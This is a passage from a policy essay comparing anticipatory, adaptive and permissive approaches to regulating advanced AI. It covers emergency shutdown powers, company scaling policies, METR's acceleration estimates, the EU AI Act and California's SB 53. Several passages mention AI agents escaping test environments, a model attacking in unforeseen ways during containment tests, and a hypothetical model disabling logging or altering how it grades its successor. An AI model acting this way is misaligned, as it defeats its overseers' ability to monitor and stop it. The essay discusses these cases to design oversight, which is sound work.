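Officials then play through the worse scenario hour by hour with people from the companies and agencies involved. They would probably find that the developer can switch off only its own computers, and that nobody has clear authority to make all three cloud companies act at once. Perez warns that stopping an agent at one point may leave it running elsewhere.

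Having found the gap, they draft a power to fill it. Perez proposes emergency authority over the infrastructure on which agents run, a duty to maintain the ability to stop them, and access to evidence for regulators and independent evaluators. An illustrative law might contain these terms:

| Question | Answer in the law |
|---|---|
| What triggers the power? | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI agents are using computers without permission, and no developer has confirmed within two hours that it has stopped them |
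| Who decides? | A named official, after hearing from a technical team that is always on call |
| What can the official order? | Cloud companies must suspend the suspected accounts for up to 72 hours and preserve the logs |
| Who checks the decision? | A judge, who must approve any extension |
| When may the agents run again? | When an independent evaluator has seen the logs and confirmed that the developer has fixed the fault |
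| What must be ready beforehand? | Emergency contacts, tested shutdown procedures and an annual drill |

The drills and shutdown procedures in the last row matter as much as the legal authority. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. People mostly lacked the legal or institutional means to stop economic and informational harms, but they mostly lacked the technical means to stop harms involving agents. A statute passed without drills and shutdown procedures would therefore be least useful for agents.

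Officials can prepare only for emergencies they think of, but some of that preparation would still help in a different one. For example, a technical team that is always on call is useful whatever goes wrong.

### Laws that take effect when a condition is met

The power in the table takes effect only after a triggering event. Lawyers call such laws contingent legislation. The US Supreme Court upheld one as early as 1813, in a case about the cargo of a ship called the *Aurora*. That law revived trade restrictions if the president proclaimed that certain events had occurred.

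Modern American unemployment insurance has a more precise trigger. Under one federal programme, unemployed people in a state can claim extra weeks of benefits when the state's rate of insured unemployment averages at least 5% over 13 weeks and is at least 20% above its level in the same weeks of the previous two years. The extra benefits stop when the rate falls. Nobody has to convene Congress or argue about whether there is a crisis. This works because officials regularly calculate the rate by a published method, and those who stand to gain cannot easily alter it.

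In *Adaptive AI Laws*, law professor Martin Skladany suggests that legislatures do the same for AI by passing laws now whose provisions take effect later, depending on what AI does. Some laws would prescribe different responses to different findings. If research showed that AI harms children's education, the law would restrict their access, and if it showed the opposite, the law would pay for more AI in schools. Others would use a sliding scale, with stricter rules for more capable models, or a single trigger for a ban. His examples include a future ban on linking AI that designs biological agents to robots that make them. Skladany calls these laws "adaptive", but they are anticipatory in the sense used here, because legislators choose the response before the event.

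He argues that companies would benefit too, because they would know what rules to expect. Politicians would no longer have to guess which path AI will take, but they would still have to guess which paths to list and find something to measure on each.

The European Union's AI Act already has extra rules for the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if the developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and then has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The developer can try to persuade the Commission that the model does not pose systemic risk. Computation is a crude measure of danger. A model's abilities are closer to what regulators care about, but they are much harder to measure than computation, which a developer can calculate before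 training starts.

### If-then commitments

AI companies have made if-then commitments, which are promises to put stated safeguards in place if a model reaches a capability threshold. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them.

Some of these triggers have worked. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger security and filters against biological weapons for its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold. Two months later, OpenAI did something similar for an agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. No regulator forced either company to act. But both could meet their commitments and still release their products, so these cases provide little evidence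 about whether a company would stop work that its competitors were continuing.

Skladany considers if-then commitments promising but insufficient, because they don't bind every laboratory, carry no penalties, and let private companies decide what is safe enough. Legislators have partly addressed this. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can fine them if they don't. But each company writes its own framework and may change it if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change. The law can therefore hold a company to its current framework but can't prevent it from adopting a weaker one.

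### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind. The policy mentioned a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin for error meant to ensure that tests gave a warning well before a model became dangerous. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its methods could not produce confident predictions about such a buffer, and that it had relied on observation and rough forecasts. It also replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold.

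On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. But it said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the unilateral commitment to pause.

Anthropic gave competition as its reason. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, which could make the world less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but considered it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who did not want the company "tying [ourselves] to the mast", although the purpose of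 a commitment made in advance is to bind the company that makes it.

The new policy still committed Anthropic to delay in two situations. The first was if Anthropic had, or would soon have, a highly capable model and there was clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up. The second was if every competitor with such a model had strong safety measures and Anthropic's were worse. Neither commitment covers the situation people worry about most, in which a less careful competitor is close behind. In April 2026, the company clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, but this does not commit it to pausing.

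The competitive argument is serious, and a law that applied to every developer would largely answer it, at least within one country. Anthropic itself wrote that third parties governing all the leading developers would probably be the best way to implement its recommendations. The episode shows that a voluntary trigger is weakest when it would burden the company most, because the company can remove it before it takes effect.

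### What counts as a doubling

In the February 2026 policy, Anthropic set a threshold for AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could refer to either AI progress or researcher productivity. In April, the company said it meant progress, and that the clarification did not significantly change the policy.

The two readings are very far apart. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a rough way to convert one into the other. Suppose that half of AI progress comes from more computation and half from better algorithms. If computation grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double:

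½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2

Researchers also need computation for experiments, so speeding up their work speeds up progress by a smaller factor. If labour and computation matter equally, tripling the rate of algorithmic improvement takes about 3² = 9 times as much research labour. Cotra's range is 4 to 9 times at first, rising to perhaps 10 by late 2026 because new ideas get harder to find. The model is very simple, but it suggests that AI would double researchers' productivity long before it doubled the pace of progress, so a trigger based on productivity would have given an earlier warning.

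### METR's assessment and Anthropic's announcement

In May, before the threshold seemed close, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey used as part of the evidence.

In August, Anthropic told the public that acceleration was below a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's private report added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. METR's reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

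The November estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled came from METR's own measurements. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks without payment, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

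A rule that starts at "a factor of two" also needs a standard of proof, because two lies inside the interval. The choice of standard matters more here than the difference between 1.97 and 2. If the rule applies unless the company can rule out a doubling, the company had reached the threshold, and would have done so with a central estimate of only about 1.4. If the rule requires 95% confidence that progress has doubled, the company had not reached it, and would not until the central estimate rose to about 2.5. Both figures assume that the interval keeps its proportions.

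METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, perhaps especially to people who worry about acceleration, but it means the public cannot check most of this evidence and has to trust METR's judgement. A government regulator could have seen the evidence in confidence and acted on it, whereas METR could only publish a partial account.

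On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amendment to the filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the policy in force by then allowed this because it covered a doubling that the company would "observe or expect". Forecasts have an advantage because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic had admitted that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But it did not identify the future models in the filing or state how much acceleration it expected from them.

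Anthropic deserves some credit for declaring an inconvenient threshold met. It may also matter that the declaration appeared in a securities filing. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. American securities law penalises companies that mislead investors in such filings, which is a form of outside enforcement, though its purpose is to protect shareholders.

The consequences were modest. Under the policy, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for threats, do ambitious security research, assess its models' alignment systematically, and publish its findings for outside review. These safeguards could be useful, but none of them halts development. For the industry as a whole, Anthropic recommends that developers at this threshold make a strong argument that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their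 own, but it does not commit to meeting that recommendation alone.

### OpenAI's halting clause

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has a stronger response at a higher threshold. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, the company is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls adequate for that level. For AI that improves itself, reaching the level means either building an agent that outperforms human research scientists or producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

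A developer that had doubled its pace, as METR estimates Anthropic has, would be past Anthropic's threshold but far from OpenAI's. OpenAI's threshold also requires the faster pace to last for several months, so a developer could produce several generations of models before the clause applied. At four weeks per generation, the pace in OpenAI's example, a developer could produce three generations in three months.

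OpenAI's leadership decides whether a model has reached the threshold, on the advice of an internal group. The framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although OpenAI says it would acknowledge the change publicly and keep its protections stronger than the competitor's. So even an explicit promise to halt can depend on what other companies do. A legislature that wanted to copy the clause would have to remove that exception, give the decision to someone else, and probably choose an earlier trigger.

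### The difference from precaution

Unlike strong precaution, anticipatory regulation lets developers work legally without proving safety until they reach the trigger. After that, the law can be as strict as any precautionary rule and may put the whole burden of proof on the developer.

The two approaches therefore differ most when nobody knows whether a model has reached the trigger. Work continues during the dispute if the regulator has to show that it has. A rule that instead requires the developer to show that it has not is precautionary in practice, and Anthropic's requirement of an affirmative case was a voluntary version of such a rule. Supporters of anticipatory regulation could also accept a compromise in which doubt leads to closer inspection rather than a halt.

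Defenders of precaution can reply that a trigger is safe only if development below it is safe. If a model that no official had thought to worry about caused a catastrophe, its development would have been lawful until then. Anticipatory regulators accept that risk to avoid a halt that might prove unnecessary. This tradeoff is better when the danger has measurable precursors and officials can act on them quickly.

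### Choosing a trigger for the model that trains its successor

Suppose the developer in the recurring example would need ten months to train the successor with its own engineers, but six if its model ran the work. Development would be about 1.7 times as fast, so a law that took effect when AI doubled the pace of development would not apply. The developer could have the model start the work immediately, with engineers reading one summary a week.

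The danger in this case comes from the lack of review, so the law needs a trigger based on review. The law might apply whenever a model makes more than a tenth of the changes to a successor's training without a person approving each one. The developer's plan would meet that condition on the first day. The law could then require 30 days' notice, an independent evaluator with access to the logs, and human approval of any change to how the model grades its successor. It could also let a named official suspend the run.

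The developer might respond by having one engineer approve 400 changes a day, which leaves little more than a minute for each. The law would have to define an adequate review, perhaps using the planted flaws described earlier. Officials would have to anticipate all this before the developer made its plan. If their scenarios had covered only models that escape or help build weapons, the run would be legal.

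## The adaptive position: starting early and revising often

Supporters of adaptive regulation argue that early rules for a new technology will be partly wrong whoever writes them, so legislators should make them easy to correct.

In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, who study technology policy at Oxford and Munich, use early steam trains to show how regulators can misjudge a new technology's risks. The authorities worried that passengers would die from lack of oxygen above 20 miles an hour, and neglected the far greater danger of exploding boilers. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser still argue against waiting, because AI keeps changing society in the meantime, and they point out that legislators get more than one attempt.

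The European Union nearly made a similar mistake with its AI Act. As Schrepel (2026) describes in *Adaptive Regulation*, the first draft, from April 2021, classified AI systems by their purpose. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a single model could suggest a diagnosis, write a story or produce software. The European Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models, which was easy only because the Act had not yet passed. Schrepel concludes that broad wording cannot make a law "future-proof" if its basic categories stop fitting the technology.

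Waiting also makes regulation politically harder. *Regulation of Emerging Risks* argues that American agencies need so much information before they can regulate that they delay, and by the time they have the information, the new industry is powerful enough to resist. Its examples include e-cigarettes and fracking. A weak early rule might avoid some of this by establishing reporting duties while the industry is small, although it is rather late to do this with AI.

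Economic theory also gives the position some support. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* models a society that learns about a technology's risks over time. In the model, the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later, which supports early limits but not a complete halt.

### How the loop works

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, which George Washington University published in September 2026, makes this approach the default for emerging technologies. A regulator issues a provisional rule, monitors the results, reviews the rule on a set date or after a set event, amends it, and then repeats the process.

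Suppose a rule requires companies to report within three days whenever an AI agent escapes its test environment. After a year, officials find that half the reports lacked logs, so nobody could work out what had happened in those cases. They amend the rule to require logs. They can fix the problem because they have a year of reports to review and the power to change the rule.

The paper separately advises on extreme outcomes, including benefits as well as risks, and its scenarios are meant partly to help people imagine these outcomes in advance. That is sensible but incomplete for AGI, because a regulator who has imagined losing control of a model must still decide whether to allow the work that might lead to it. Where companies may evade a rule, the paper recommends preparing to cope with the danger as well as trying to prevent it. For instance, if a limit on dangerous models might drive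 some developers abroad, a government could also protect its hospitals against attacks by such models.

Under planned review, a law fixes in advance when it will be reviewed and by whom, whereas legislators often reopen laws in response to a scandal, an election or a lobbying campaign. Bennear and Wiener, in *Instrument Choice for Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies*, give the example of American air-quality standards, which the government must review every five years. They contrast this with rules that adjust without a further decision, much like the triggers that anticipatory regulators favour. Automatic adjustment suits cases where regulators already have enough data to set the thresholds, which is rarely true of AGI.

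A sunset clause forces a decision by making a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. The American ban on many semi-automatic weapons, passed in 1994, ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. If legislators are deadlocked, the expiry of a restriction lets companies go ahead, while the expiry of a permission makes them stop.

Regulators can also collect evidence in a regulatory sandbox, where a company tries out a product under an agreed plan and official supervision. Britain's financial regulator opened an influential one in 2016. Under the EU AI Act, a company that follows its sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is not fined under the Act for breaches in the sandbox. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives August 2027 as the deadline for every member state to have a sandbox running. But sandbox results can mislead,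 because companies volunteer and some problems appear only when millions of people use a product.

### Medicines licensed in stages

Medicine offers a well-developed example. Normally a company must complete its trials before it can sell a drug. But when patients badly need a treatment, the European Union can grant a conditional authorisation on less complete data if the likely benefits outweigh the risks. The authorisation lasts one year, and to renew it the company must report on the studies regulators ordered it to finish.

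The COVID-19 vaccine from BioNTech and Pfizer went through these stages:

| Date | What the authorisation allowed | Data |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Vaccinating people aged 16 and over | A trial of about 44,000 people; the companies had to follow participants for two years and send monthly safety reports |
| May 2021 | Adding ages 12 to 15 | A trial of about 2,300 adolescents |
| November 2021 | Adding ages 5 to 11, at a third of the dose | A trial of about 2,300 children |
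| October 2022 | A standard authorisation, without yearly renewal | Further results from the studies that regulators had ordered |

Monitoring also changed what doctors told patients. In July 2021, European regulators added heart inflammation to the vaccine's list of very rare side effects after reports from people who had received it.

Regulators can also withdraw a conditional authorisation. In 2016, the European Commission authorised Lartruvo for a rare group of cancers because, in a trial of 133 people, patients who took it lived about a year longer than the others. The Commission required a larger trial, which found in January 2019 that the drug did not prolong life. It withdrew the authorisation that July.

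This system works partly because regulators decide in advance which study will settle the question, and because the permission lapses if nobody renews it. It loosens a precautionary rule without abandoning it, since a conditional authorisation still requires good evidence from trials before the first sale. A regulator can also stop doctors from prescribing a drug more easily than it can retrieve an AI model that people have already copied.

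### How adaptive the EU AI Act is

Schrepel uses 14 criteria in four groups to measure how adaptive a law is. The groups cover whether regulators must collect usable data, what triggers a review, who can change which parts of the law, and whether any institution is responsible for learning from experience and proposing changes. One criterion is whether regulators can loosen the rules as well as tighten them. He warns that a law officials can only tighten risks overregulation, while one they can only loosen may end up serving the industry.

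In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, Schrepel (2025) applied the criteria to eight EU digital laws. He found that about three quarters require some data collection, but only one requires real-time monitoring, and only the Commission can start a revision of any of them. The AI Act does better than most because it has yearly reviews, defined indicators and a board that can recommend amendments. The criteria show whether a law provides the means for revision, but not whether officials use those means well.

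The Commission can change some parts of the Act by delegated act, which it adopts itself but the Parliament or the Council of member governments can veto. Changing the other parts requires new legislation.

| Part of the Act | How it can change | Required review |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | New legislation | Every year |
| High-risk uses within eight listed areas | Delegated act | Every year |
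| The eight areas themselves | New legislation | By August 2028, then every four years |
| Computing threshold for models with systemic risk | Delegated act | No fixed date; "when necessary" |
| Definition of an AI system | New legislation | By August 2029, then every four years, as part of a general review |

The computing threshold matters most for AGI. Article 51 of the Act requires the Commission to update the 10²⁵-operation figure if better algorithms or hardware make it obsolete. But the yearly review does not cover the rules for general-purpose models, and Article 112 does not require a review of the whole law, including those rules, until August 2029.

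### The first review and the first amendments

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but the Commission did not deliver its first yearly review until May 2026. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) examined 3,791 incidents from a database based mostly on news coverage. The latest incident dated from May 2025, a year before the review. Officials looked more closely at about 30% of the incidents, but some of the summaries were too short to classify. Most governments that responded thought it was too early to change anything, since enforcement had not started.

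The review did find one clear gap in the Act's bans, which did not cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Legislators soon closed this gap, but through ordinary legislation. In November 2025, the Commission had proposed an amending law, mainly to simplify the Act and delay parts of it. The final version, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), added a ban on such systems, which has applied since 2 December 2026. Parliament voted for the law less than four weeks after the review arrived, so the review was probably not the main cause of the ban.

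The same law postponed the rules for the listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. It also requires companies only to support their staff in learning about AI, where before they had to make sure that staff understood it.

Legislators justified the delay by pointing to missing technical standards and unprepared national authorities. The concern about standards had merit, since according to the European Parliament, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. But the delay also postpones evidence about how the rules work. The review due in August 2028 can draw on at most eight months of experience with the listed high-risk uses, and none with AI in regulated products.

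### Whether the Act is precautionary or risk-based

Critics often call the EU AI Act precautionary. The Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) describes precaution as "permissioned innovation", where the law forbids or discourages trial and error in advance. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments mostly bought time. The European Commission, on its *AI Act* page, calls the rules risk-based because they sort AI systems into four levels, from minimal to unacceptable risk. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm.

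Each label fits part of the law. The rules for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, are precautionary in their timing because, once they apply, a company will have to show compliance before selling the product, though it can usually do the assessment itself. Article 52 of the Act also puts the burden on developers of the largest models to rebut the presumption that their models pose systemic risk, but a developer that fails takes on extra duties rather than being ordered to stop.

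The procedure for adding high-risk uses is much less precautionary. The European Commission says that novelty and public concern are not enough, and that a new use must pose a "demonstrable and comparable risk" relative to uses already on the list. To remove a use, the Commission must demonstrate that it no longer poses a high risk, so the list stays the same when the evidence is inconclusive. The bans fit neither label especially well, because legislators prohibited practices such as social scoring mainly for violating people's rights, not because the harm was uncertain.

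### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has a simpler review procedure. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains. According to a California Legislature analysis, the state's technology department must recommend each year from January 2027 whether to update these definitions. The emergency services office must produce an anonymised yearly report on critical safety incidents.

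The department can only make recommendations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that an earlier draft would have let the attorney general change the definitions directly, but the final law requires the legislature to adopt any update. This is more democratic but slower, so a dangerous model trained with less computation than the threshold could stay outside the law until legislators acted. The state may still go further. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight in November.

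### Rules that nobody revises

A duty to review a rule does not guarantee that anybody will change it. The American ozone standard of 1979 stayed the same until 1997, despite the five-year reviews. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser admit that agreement on a rule is often hard to reach and that institutions tend to prefer stability, so rules persist even when there is evidence for changing them. They propose making learning a continuous part of regulation and having regulators examine how well they learn. But an institution that resists revising its rules seems unlikely to be more willing to revise itself.

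Expiry dates are probably a better remedy. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in the United States in 2011 with no expiry date. The required follow-up trial found no benefit in 2019, but the manufacturer contested withdrawal, and the drug stayed on the market until 2023. European regulators took six months to withdraw Lartruvo. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Lartruvo's manufacturer did not contest withdrawal as Makena's did, but it matters who has to act when a trial fails.

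Frequent revision can also make it hard for companies to know what the law requires, and Schrepel warns that a regulator with unlimited freedom to change rules could enforce them arbitrarily. A law can limit this danger by stating which parts officials may change, on what evidence and with how much notice.

### Who controls the evidence

Regulated companies hold much of the evidence that a review needs. If bad results lead to stricter rules, a company has a reason to avoid looking for them or to describe them in the mildest terms. The Commission's first review shows the problem for an outside reviewer, because a database built from news reports will rarely include a failure inside a laboratory that never became public.

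SB 53 improves on this by making developers report critical safety incidents to the state, but the California Legislature exempted these reports from the public records law, so outside researchers will mostly see totals. Secrecy may encourage companies to report honestly, and it protects details that could help attackers. But it also means few people can tell whether officials drew the right conclusion.

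Staged licensing changes the incentive by making the company's permission depend on its data. A drug company that does not finish its required study risks losing the right to sell the drug. Because the company may still be tempted to design a flattering study, regulators agree on the design beforehand and can inspect the records. An AI regulator would need similar powers, including direct access to logs and the right to send its own evaluators. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that outsiders can learn a lot this way, although a company that admits them voluntarily can decide what they may publish.

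### A staged permission for the model that trains its successor

An adaptive regulator might let the developer in the recurring example start now, but on a small scale. For the first 60 days, the model could train only a miniature version of the successor, and engineers would check every change. The developer would give the regulator direct access to the logs. If the engineers found no flaws, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit on the rate of flaws in such changes.

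The regulator could then allow a larger run in which engineers checked a random fifth of the changes. The regulator would suspend permission if the model tried to switch off the logging or alter how it graded its own work. Each stage would end on a fixed date, and the model would have to stop unless the regulator had approved the next stage.

The developer would save some time, and the regulator would get better evidence than from tests alone. However, results from the small run may not hold for the large one. A flaw might appear only in a more capable successor, or result from thousands of changes that each looked harmless. The regulator would then rely on good early results to allow a run that it should have stopped.

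Adaptive regulators and supporters of strong precaution would disagree about that step. Supporters of precaution would want the developer to show, before the larger run, that results from the small one carry over. An adaptive regulator would more readily allow the larger run and watch it closely to find out whether they do. That is reasonable if the worst likely result is a bad model that engineers can delete, but not if the successor might escape before anyone notices the flaw, because the expiry date helps only if the model is still under control when the permission runs out.

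Neither the EU nor California currently requires the developer to get such permission. The EU's AI Act exempts most research and development before release, so the developer might have to notify the Commission about the successor but would not need approval for its training methods. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. With quarterly reports, officials might not read about a six-month training run until it was half finished.

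## The case for allowing development by default

Supporters of default permission think a developer should be free to start a training run unless somebody can show that it would cause harm. They do not see this freedom as a gap in the law, because they think courts and regulators can deal with whatever goes wrong.

### Permissionless innovation and the proactionary principle

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, is probably the best-known advocate of "permissionless innovation", the idea that people may generally try new technologies without asking permission first. In the institute's *Weekend Interview*, he calls precaution the "mother, may I" approach. In his essay for the Technology Liberation Front, he argues that the law should treat innovation as innocent until proven guilty. Critics would have to prove the risk, using an analysis that also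 counts the downsides of a restriction.

Thierer also uses the name "proactionary principle", which comes from the philosopher Max More's 2004 proposal for a rival to the precautionary principle. Under More's principle, policymakers would "protect the freedom to innovate and progress" while planning for side effects. They would judge risks by the available science rather than by public fear, and count the opportunities that restrictions destroy.

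The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, used similar reasoning to oppose the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on the day Sanders and Casar announced it. In *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026), ITIF president Daniel Castro says that AI's benefits are "already tangible, while many of the most dire risks remain speculative". He wants safety research to proceed alongside development, and warns that China would not stop. ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) suggests monitoring incidents and auditing high-risk systems instead of a ban.

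Castro's comparison is uneven because the tangible benefits come from existing models, whereas the benefits of AGI are as much a forecast as its dangers. His point is stronger against this bill, which might outlaw models that people already use, than it would be against a narrower one.

### Delay has victims too

Sunstein's objection that precautions carry risks of their own is central to this position. People injured by a bad product can usually be identified, but nobody can name the patients a delayed treatment would have saved.

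The two sides sometimes cite the same research. In a letter to AI companies, Sanders gave the AI-assisted creation of new viruses at Stanford as a reason to pause. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) replies in *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues* that these viruses attack bacteria. They quickly overcame bacteria that had evolved resistance to a natural virus, so they might lead to treatments for drug-resistant infections.

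The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to draw attention to AI risk, has tried to calculate what is lost by delaying superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, since about 170,000 people die every day in a world without superintelligence.

His simplest model counts only people alive today and offers two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, people live another 40 years on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. With a probability of failure x, launching increases life expectancy when

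(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when x is below about 97%. The assumption about medicine does most of the work here. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the cut-off would be 33%.

People could also wait while researchers made the technology safer. The table shows the wait that maximises life expectancy in Bostrom's second model.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
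|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the model, waiting another year is worthwhile, roughly, if it would reduce the risk of catastrophe by more than the chance of dying before a successful launch. If the risk falls by 10% a year, launching becomes the better choice once the chance of killing everyone is down to about 19%, which is more than nine times what Aaronson said he would accept.

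The results also depend on what people value. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, so that launching at once is best in the basic model. If people discount future years of life by 3% annually, the best wait becomes 29 years, because the extra centuries of life count for much less. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, an immediate launch is best again. If people are also moderately reluctant to gamble with their lives, the best wait is about four years. Bostrom notes that old and sick people have more reason than others to want an early launch.

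The model simplifies by assuming a life expectancy of 40 years with a constant death rate, which means that about 2.5% of people die each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, or about 0.76% of a world population of 8.2 billion. The model therefore overstates deaths during a delay of a few years by a factor of about three. With the lower death rate, and a risk falling by 10% a year, waiting would remain worthwhile until the risk was down to 6% or 7%. The recommended wait for a starting risk of 20% would grow from eight months to about 11 years.

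Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations. He acknowledges that counting them could justify even a very long delay, if it made extinction less likely.

Bostrom does not endorse any policy on the basis of these models. His tentative advice is to move quickly to AGI and then be ready to pause before full deployment, because he expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the actual system. In his scenarios, the best pause usually lasts months or a few years. That advice fits rather poorly with allowing development by default, since somebody has to make the pause happen. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause voluntarily and use up some of its lead, but he thinks that lead is currently a few months at most.

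### Learning from mistakes

Thierer also argues that people discover many of a technology's faults only by using it. Reviewers can check only for faults they have thought of, so an approval rule may miss real dangers while guarding against some that never appear. In 1988 the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky criticised precaution as a demand for "trial without error", according to an article in Reason. Mistaken rules can also last a long time. Thierer cites a 2017 survey which found that 68% of US federal regulations had never been updated.

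The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, gives a historical example in *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024). Some early laws required a man with a red flag to walk in front of each motor car. Regulators were used to runaway horses, so they kept cars to walking pace, although a trained driver could control a car better than a horse. The laws also gave pedestrians less reason to learn how to behave around fast traffic.

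*Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (Howell, 2024), also published by AEI, applies this argument to language models. Howell argues that risk management assumes regulators know the possible outcomes. But language models and the societies that use them are unpredictable, so no review can prevent harms that nobody could have foreseen. She concludes that some harm is inevitable while people learn, and recommends rules for particular uses and ways of compensating victims, such as insurance. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) similarly argues that the EU AI Act's procedures derive from precaution and were designed for an older kind of AI.

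Howell is right that a safety certificate cannot cover harms nobody has imagined. But a supporter of strong precaution could accept her whole diagnosis and conclude that the models should be delayed. Her remedy has a similar weakness, because insurers need a probability estimate to set a premium, and they have no reliable one under deep uncertainty.

The method also works only if people can survive and study the errors. According to LawAI (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents in the summer of 2026. Londoño attributes the Anthropic and Meta incidents to testers who had given the models internet access by mistake. He takes OpenAI's more seriously, because its model attacked in a way the testers had not foreseen, but he thinks the right response is to build better test environments. He argues that a pause would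 deprive defenders of the models they need to stay ahead of attackers. Improving the tests without a pause is a reasonable response to an intrusion that Hugging Face was able to stop. It would be less reassuring against a model capable enough to resist being stopped, and testers will presumably keep making mistakes.

### Who gains from an approval system

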